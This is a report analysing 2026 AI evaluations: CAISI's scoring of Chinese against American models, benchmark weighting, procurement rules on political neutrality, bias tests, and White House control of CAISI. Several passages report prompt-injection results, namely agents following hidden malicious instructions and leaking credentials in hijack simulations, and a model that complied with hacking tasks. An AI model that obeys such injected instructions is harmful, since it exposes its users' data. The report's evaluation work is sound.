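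The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their ability θ. A single number can therefore describe the gap between two models, but this requires a strong assumption that the better model has the same advantage in odds on every task, whether it is a geometry problem or a cyberattack.

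CAISI reports ability in points, with 200 points multiplying the odds by three. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 has roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. (In July CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points, which gives about 14. The difference comes from rounding.)

Twelve times the odds does not mean twelve times as many solved tasks. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a hard task, GPT-5.5 has a 58% chance. If V4 Pro has a 90% chance of solving an easy task, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance. On a benchmark split equally between these two kinds of task, V4 Pro would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%, a much less dramatic gap than a twelvefold difference in odds suggests.

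Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the ratio of odds is probably between 10 and 16. This margin covers chance variation in the results CAISI collected, but not the uncertainty from choosing these tests over others.

### How three tests produced most of the gap

V4 Pro's results varied widely by subject. On the three mathematics contests it scored 96% to 97%, against 96% to 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. If the evaluation had covered only mathematics, the two models would have looked nearly equal.

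Each subject had equal weight, so a test counted for less if it shared its subject with others. Of the nine tests V4 Pro took, three covered mathematics, and each carried less than 7% of the total. CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, was the only hacking test and carried 20%, as did ARC-AGI-2. PortBench shared its subject with one other test and carried 10%. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on each of CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which together carried half the weight, and by no more than 7 points on any other test.

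The formula further increases the influence of difficult tests. The information one result gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the task. This is about 0.25 for a task the model solves 44% of the time and 0.04 for one it solves 96% of the time, so the harder task is about six times as informative.

The next table shows how the verdict changes with which tests are chosen and how they are weighted. It uses simple averages of CAISI's published percentages, not its fitted scores, so it illustrates the effect but does not reproduce CAISI's calculation. It includes Anthropic's Opus 4.6 because DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as its equal.

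| Tests and weights | Average lead of GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro | Average lead of Opus 4.6 over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Five subjects, equal weight (CAISI's choice) | 20 points | 8 points |
| Nine tests, equal weight | 14 points | 5 points |
| Four subjects, without abstract reasoning | 17 points | 5 points |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 5 points | 1 point |

Without those three tests, V4 Pro is almost level with Opus 4.6 in CAISI's own data, as DeepSeek had claimed. Brand and Lambert (2026) focused their criticism on the same three tests in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models. They noted that PortBench is private, that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and that CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with item response theory. CAISI disclosed the estimate and the scoring difference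 in its table.

GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests that both models took, and seven points higher on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, then about eight months old, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, then about six months old. GLM-5.2 may have earned the better verdict through its hacking skill, or it may have benefited because CAISI removed abstract reasoning from the test suite. The published scores are not enough to tell which, because CAISI reported no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro.

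### The dispute over eight months

By CAISI's account, DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it "about 8 months" behind. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, but developers don't always choose tests that flatter their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), counts 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

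Other estimates fall mostly between the two figures. The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks in a capabilities index, while UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro with American models, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
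| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

CAISI's figure of eight months is close to the long-run average gap that Epoch AI found for Chinese models. Sources disagree more about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the gap is widening on CAISI's chart but roughly constant on an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Brand and Lambert found that the gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index had stayed at three to seven months since early 2025. Epoch, like CAISI, uses item response theory, so the method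 alone cannot explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from the choice of tests and from Epoch's comparison here being between open and closed models, not between countries.

Converting a score into a lag in months adds another source of error, which a single figure doesn't show. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Matching K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag of eight months, and matching it with Gemini 3 Pro gives five. K2.6's confidence interval, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes both of those scores and that of GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as K2.6.

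The gap can sound very different when it isn't measured in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. This doesn't contradict CAISI's figure, because a small difference in score can correspond to many months if progress on a test is slow.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 appeared. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen to ninth by September as new American models came out.

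### What outsiders can check

PortBench is a held-out test, which guards against contamination but means that outsiders cannot rerun it. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, with 74% against 81%, but much worse on PortBench. This may be because PortBench is harder, rather than because DeepSeek trained its model towards the public test, since OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini also dropped from 73% on SWE-bench Verified to 41% on PortBench.

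CAISI also says that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite". If so, it did not choose the tests by looking at V4 Pro's scores and keeping the worst. But earlier results could still have influenced its choice. CAISI knew from its September 2025 report that DeepSeek's models lagged most in software and hacking, and by May 2026 it had new tests in both subjects. It had legitimate reasons to test both, since hacking is a security risk and software is a major commercial use. Its V4 Pro report gives no dated plan that would let outsiders check when it fixed the list.

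As another safeguard, CAISI reproduced results that developers had reported. It matched Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 on GPQA and a mathematics contest, as it had matched DeepSeek's on GPQA. For the mathematics tests it also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended; GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. These steps are good evidence that CAISI did not handicap the Chinese models on question-and-answer tests. They are weaker evidence about the tests that account for most of the gap, in which an agent works through many steps with software tools.

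Brand and Lambert object that CAISI ran those tests with a simple standard agent and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in more elaborate software such as Claude Code. The same objection applies to Epoch. Better software could raise every model's score, so it is unclear which country's models would gain more. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in real performance, but Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

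Separate tests by UK AISI support part of CAISI's verdict. Using 70 hacking tasks of its own, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, as CAISI did. It placed V4 Pro level with Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4 Pro. In a longer simulated attack on a corporate network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker American model released seven months before it. These results make it unlikely that CAISI's choice of tasks created the hacking gap, but they can't support its verdict on other subjects.

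UK AISI and CAISI then assessed Kimi K3 together, and their report is in some ways harder to check than CAISI's earlier ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases K3's overall hacking score on one benchmark, the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, because the way the model was hosted limited what the institutes could run. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the institutes did not name. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier.

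UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and gave K3's overall score a wider margin of error than other models'. They also included evidence that K3 had considerable skill. In one of ten attempts, it completed the simulated corporate attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models succeeded in six or seven.

### Cost and safety

CAISI's September 2025 report made American models look cheaper. NIST announced that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. Seven months later the result reversed, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

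That comparison includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. GPT-5.4 mini was a reasonable match in ability, with 749 points against V4 Pro's 800. But the price filter removed the models that would have made DeepSeek look cheapest. GPT-5, which CAISI considered V4 Pro's equal in ability, does not appear in the cost comparison.

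UK AISI compared models by hacking performance and did not exclude expensive ones. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. These figures use advertised prices and cover only hacking, so they are not a general estimate. Even so, a buyer who read only CAISI's report could badly underestimate how much cheaper the Chinese model was than some American alternatives.

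Some safety results for Chinese models also improved. In September 2025 NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. In July 2026 none of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more rounds of automated attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed American ones. CAISI had switched to its own private hijacking test by then, so the 2025 and 2026 results are not directly comparable.

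GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which were not worded that way. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But CAISI tested the American models with their developers' additional safety systems switched on, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and GLM-5.2 without any. This setup matches what people get when they run an open-weight model themselves, but it compares an American product with a Chinese model alone.

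For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' safety systems so that refusals would not lower the scores. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do. But the report then shows American models at their most capable in one part and at their safest in another, although the public cannot get a version that is fully both. CAISI disclosed both settings, but a reader of the summary would probably miss the difference.

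### Political uses and the question of bias

The political framing was clearest in 2025. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) says the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

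The software developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report a "hit piece" and pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek's models. NIST's announcement supports the second claim. The stolen login credentials it mentions came from simulations in which an attacker had hijacked the agent, which shows a security weakness rather than hostile intent by DeepSeek. That weakness is still a good reason for caution, and Lutnick's choice of words does not make the measurements wrong.

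The Decoder went further and suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", but gave no evidence beyond the contrast with the Artificial Analysis index. It is unclear which result would serve such an agenda, because politicians who wanted a tougher response to Chinese AI could use either one. They could cite a large gap to argue that American buyers can do without Chinese models, or a small gap to argue that the models are more threatening. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave "near-frontier performance" as a reason for the models' spread in the American economy, and proposed measures against them. Khanna cited a gap of three to six months to argue for more testing.

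Some of CAISI's findings also favor Chinese models. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest by 93.1% to 91.8%, and that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. It dropped abstract reasoning, in which V4 Pro had done badly. CAISI would have had little reason to do any of this if it were determined to make Chinese models look weak.

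The reports therefore give good evidence that the choice of tests, weights and conditions changed the size of the American lead, and that some of these choices favoured American models. They give little evidence that anyone made the choices to favour those models. Showing that would take records of which tests CAISI considered and rejected, or instructions from its superiors about the result.

Bias also affects which countries' models a government examines. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, argues that international AI policy has scrutinised American models and given China "a free pass". It says that Britain's institute had published assessments only of American systems until 2026. The official supports tougher measures against Chinese developers and so has a stake in this argument, but the imbalance would matter regardless. Even if both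 institutes had run every test fairly, Britain's would have documented the failings of American models more fully, and the American one those of Chinese models.

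## Tests of political neutrality in AI models

While CAISI was looking for the influence of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in Chinese models, the US government began to demand political neutrality from the language models its agencies buy. Developers published tests of their models' neutrality in the same period. Officials and developers have not agreed on how to measure neutrality, so a model can look balanced on one test and slanted on another.

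### From the order against "woke AI" to contract terms

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that it not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

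The first example in the 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. People of any political view can check that error against the historical record. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts. Researchers study both empirically, so a model that reported their findings could satisfy the order's truth-seeking principle and still seem to violate its ideological neutrality principle.

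Vendors can comply with the neutrality principle fairly easily by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any conversation), its specifications or its evaluations. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to correct the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, turned the order into instructions. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every language model vendor for an acceptable use policy, a system card or similar document, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented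 topics" as an example of a method. The memo doesn't set a benchmark or a passing score. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Vendors can therefore choose the test and report results selectively, as they can with safety scores. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

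Individual agencies then had to write the principles into their own purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in a May letter that covers all new solicitations and orders for language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, took longer and rewrote its contract clause twice.

| Version of the GSA clause | Contractor's duty | Ideology |
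|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the model follows the two principles | Names DEI as an example of dogma |
| June 2026 draft | "Ensure" that it follows them | Bans "ideological dogma" in general |
| In force since October 19, 2026 | Use "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

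*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that GSA's June draft tightened only the neutrality terms of the March draft and relaxed most of the others. Under the June draft, the government could test a model at any time without notice, on benchmarks it would reveal only if it used the result against the contractor. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final clause replaced the detailed neutrality duties with a single duty to make reasonable efforts.

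*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the policy still lets the government run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes a model's output more biased. GSA capped contractors' liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. Contractors must also disclose whether anyone modified the model to satisfy a foreign government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

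The software industry had objected to the drafts, and the trade group BSA called implementing the principles "infeasible". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, attributed the retreat to the requirement being "unworkable" technically and contractually. Contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods related to the principles on request, although the clause no longer lists them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported tests for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, but with less room than the drafts gave.

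### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in the autumn of 2025, after the order but before OMB's memo. Neither mentioned the order, but Fortune (2025) wrote that the new procurement rules were putting pressure on the industry and that complaints about bias could become a serious business risk.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, one extreme asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" and the other claims that the country is "being invaded". A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

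- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. It gave no scores for rivals' models. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models could be slanted, or the liberal questions could be more provocative, since OpenAI described no check that the two sets were equally extreme.

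OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code. If one request in 1,000 were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in almost 10% of political answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to two opposite requests. Anthropic began publishing results from a manual version in February 2025, five months before the order, so the order did not prompt the method. The automated version came out four weeks before OMB's memo, which gave prompt pairs as its example. OMB may have taken the idea from Anthropic, but it cited no source.

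The automated test has 150 topics from American politics and nine types of task, such as essays, stories and jokes, which makes 1,350 pairs. The scoring rule is in an archived copy of Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* from June 2026, which still held the first version. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both responses and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of more than 0.5. This cut-off discards a lot of information, because a model that got 0.51 on every pair would score 100%, while one that got 0.49 would score 0%.

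| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own, with instructions to be even-handed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own, with instructions to be even-handed |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably affect results, so Claude may have had an advantage over GPT-5. A company that builds on Claude directly can leave out Anthropic's instructions, so Claude's score may not apply to that company's product. However, two competitors' models scored higher than Anthropic's on Anthropic's own test, which a Claude model graded.

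To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts per model. The two graders agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. Agreement this high is easier to reach when most pairs are even-handed, because two careless graders who nearly always chose "similarly helpful" would also agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

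Anthropic reported a kappa of 0.55 for the two graders, Claude and GPT-5. With 92% observed agreement, that implies chance agreement of about 82%, so the graders were only moderately consistent on pairs that were hard to judge. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked it as uneven.

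Anthropic separately scored how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 35%. Anthropic had first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which would have put it behind Grok 4 and Llama 4. The opposing-views measure mixes balance with evasion, because its top grade goes to responses so full of hedging that the reader can hardly find a position.

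A third kind of test gives a chatbot a political quiz written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tried this on seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the shift of power in Washington. This is consistent with Grok 4's 96% on Anthropic's test, because a quiz measures the opinions a chatbot expresses, and a chatbot with strong opinions can still write equally good essays for both sides. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice quizzes cover only a narrow part of what people do with chatbots.

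### One pair of prompts under four rules

Suppose an evaluator gives four hypothetical models the prompts "Write a short essay arguing that voters should have to show photo ID" and "Write a short essay arguing that voters should not have to show photo ID".

- Model A declines both requests in the same two sentences.
- Model B writes 300 words for each side, but supports one side with figures and examples and the other with slogans.
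- Model C writes 300 words for one side and 180 for the other, with equally good arguments and no errors.
- Model D writes two essays of equal length and persuasiveness, but one relies on an invented statistic.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Equal refusal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Equal quality of argument | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
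| Factual accuracy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Model A passes every rule even though its responses help nobody. Anthropic's main score comes closest to the rule on quality, but none of its three options covers two responses that are equally unhelpful, so it needs the separate refusal score to catch Model A. The main score could also miss what Model D made up, because Anthropic's criteria for arguments are evidence and persuasiveness. Accuracy appears only in the criteria for explanations, analysis and advice.

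OpenAI's test would penalise Model A for refusing. But it grades each answer separately, so it would not detect that Model B argued one side better than the other. Its rule on one-sided coverage would not apply, because both prompts ask for a one-sided essay.

Accuracy conflicts with writing equally good essays for both sides when the evidence strongly favors one side. A model that sticks to the evidence will write a weaker essay for the other side and score lower on even-handedness, while one that argues both sides equally well has to exaggerate the weaker case. The executive order requires both truthfulness and neutrality but has no rule for choosing between them.

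### Tests for the Chinese government's positions

CAISI's narrative test measures slant in only one direction, unlike Anthropic's. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as American models. The ratio alone gives little indication of how often the models did this, since rates of 4% and 1% would produce the same ratio as 60% and 15%.

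In December CAISI published "CCP alignment scores" for Kimi K2 Thinking. The score is the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and narratives since its DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

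Neither summary gives the number of questions or identifies who decided which narratives were misleading. CAISI refers readers to the methods section of its full DeepSeek report. The score counts agreement with a list, so whoever writes the list decides which of the party's claims count as false. CAISI left the test out of its 2026 reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked more than 25 models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The questions were in English, Spanish, Russian, and simplified and traditional Chinese. The study scored each answer between −1 and +1, treating an answer as "pro-China" if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or favors government authority.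 This measure is broader than CAISI's, which counted narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate. Under Ozerov's definition, an accurate answer that credits the government with reducing poverty could also count as pro-China.

The results were mixed. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, citing documentation by the United Nations and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and some, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for Chinese models. Kimi K2 Thinking's higher score in Chinese may therefore partly reflect the Chinese-language text that models learn from, not only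 deliberate censorship.

Test conditions also affected the results. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally reduced its pro-China lean, as did running Chinese models as coding agents, typically. Forcing yes/no answers sometimes changed the results substantially and made models much more likely to reason about which answer was expected.

Refusals are also hard to score, and Ozerov lets readers choose among three methods. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and averages −0.5 on the other 60. Its overall score is −0.3 if each refusal counts as 0, +0.1 if each counts as +1, and −0.5 if the evaluator excludes refusals. The same answers can therefore make the model look critical of China or slightly favorable to it.

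Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions, but that other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. China's rules encourage such answers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. The 2024 technical document that developers use for their security assessments also limits refusals. A model must refuse at least 95% of sampled questions likely to produce forbidden content, but no more than 5% of sampled questions on subjects that include China's political system and history, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

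GLM-5.3 Flash's answer on human rights counts as critical on Ozerov's scale and would probably fail a Chinese assessment. However, the Chinese rules apply to services for the public in China, and a company abroad can run an open-weight model without the filters of a domestic service. The American rules cover only what the government buys, so companies can sell a partisan chatbot to everyone else. Under GSA's clause, a contractor would have to disclose that a developer had changed its model to comply with China's content rules.

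### The argument that no neutral reference point exists

A bias score measures how far an answer is from a reference point, and critics of neutrality tests argue that every choice of reference point is political. An evaluator could use the midpoint between the two main parties, but it moves whenever one party moves and would be different in France or India. Public opinion is another option, but the public can be wrong about facts. Evidence can show what a border policy costs, but not how much weight to give the people it turns away.

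Equal treatment of both sides avoids these problems, but somebody has to decide which questions have two sides that deserve it. Few people would want equally persuasive essays for and against slavery. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints", and OpenAI expects balance where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Both phrases leave the developer to decide which views qualify. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and OpenAI found that even its own examples of objective answers did not score a perfect 0.

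Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of aim, which means not trying to favor a side, from neutrality of effect, which means not favoring one in practice. The executive order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, which is a rule about aims. Tests of a model's answers measure effects, and a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it.

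The objection is stronger against treating any neutrality score as final than against particular findings. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other is slanted by almost any standard, and an evaluator can report that without a theory of neutrality.

One reply to the objection is to publish the criteria so that readers can judge them. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, and Ozerov stated whose perspective the definition of "pro-China" reflects. Readers who reject that perspective can at least see how it affects the result. The secret government benchmarks GSA proposed in June would have removed this protection, and contractors could have lost business over a definition they had never seen.

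Another reply is to use a politically balanced panel of people and count an answer as neutral only if both sides consider it fair. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise, but both companies' main scores come from language models. A panel of ten people would have to make 13,500 judgements to grade one model on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. Somebody would still have to choose the panel, and drawing it from the two main American parties could leave out everyone else. Both sides might also accept the same false claim.

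Consistency tests avoid most disputes over content because the evaluator compares a model's answers with one another, not with a correct answer. Paired prompts compare a model's answers to opposing sides, and asking the same question in several languages compares its answers to different audiences. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and people who disagree about the party can still agree that the model treats the two audiences differently. But a model would pass a consistency test if it repeated the party's positions equally often in every language, or if it wrote two equally good essays on the same false premise.

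## Who controls, funds and gives access to the evaluators

Even a careful test has little effect if someone can stop the evaluator from running it or publishing the result. Governments control their evaluators through appointments and orders, funders through money, and developers through access to their models. In 2026 all three forms of control affected CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

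### The White House and the American centre

CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he took the job. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials attribute the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Transformer also cites hostility towards Anthropic as part of the reason. Neither article names anyone who took part in the decision, and in August Khanna was still asking the Commerce Secretary to justify it.

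Chris Fall took over the same month. On May 5 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that the centre would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI could examine models before and after release, partly on classified systems. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

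*White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by May 21. The Hindustan Times story says it was removed because White House officials wanted it down while they completed an executive order on testing. There is no sign that the agreements themselves ended, and Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing models.

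Trump postponed the AI executive order on May 21, the day he was due to sign it, saying he thought it "could've been a blocker". One draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its public release, while some companies wanted about 14. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, had lobbied against the earlier draft. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release.

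The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". They consult NIST and several White House officials.
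2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold.
3. The NSA director decides, after consulting security officials and the president's science adviser. NIST is not on the list of people to consult at this step.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

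The order rules out any licence or permit requirement. Its benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at cyberattacks would not be covered. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing from the Congressional Research Service, points out that the order provides no new money and leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem.

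A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order, though it could continue its internal work. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group a job CAISI was already doing.

### Why CAISI published again in July

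CAISI finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released the assessment on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Later that month it published the joint report on Kimi K3 with UK AISI. NIST's website also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on August 14, and an incident-handling guide released under the centre's new name. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad.

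The June instruction either ended early or did not apply to Chinese models. Officials had meant it to last while they carried out the order, but they did not complete the testing framework until August, after both July reports. An exception for Chinese models fits these dates better, and it is consistent with CAISI's duty under the AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of them. All three model releases since June concern Chinese open-weight models. This is still an inference, because nobody has published the instruction.

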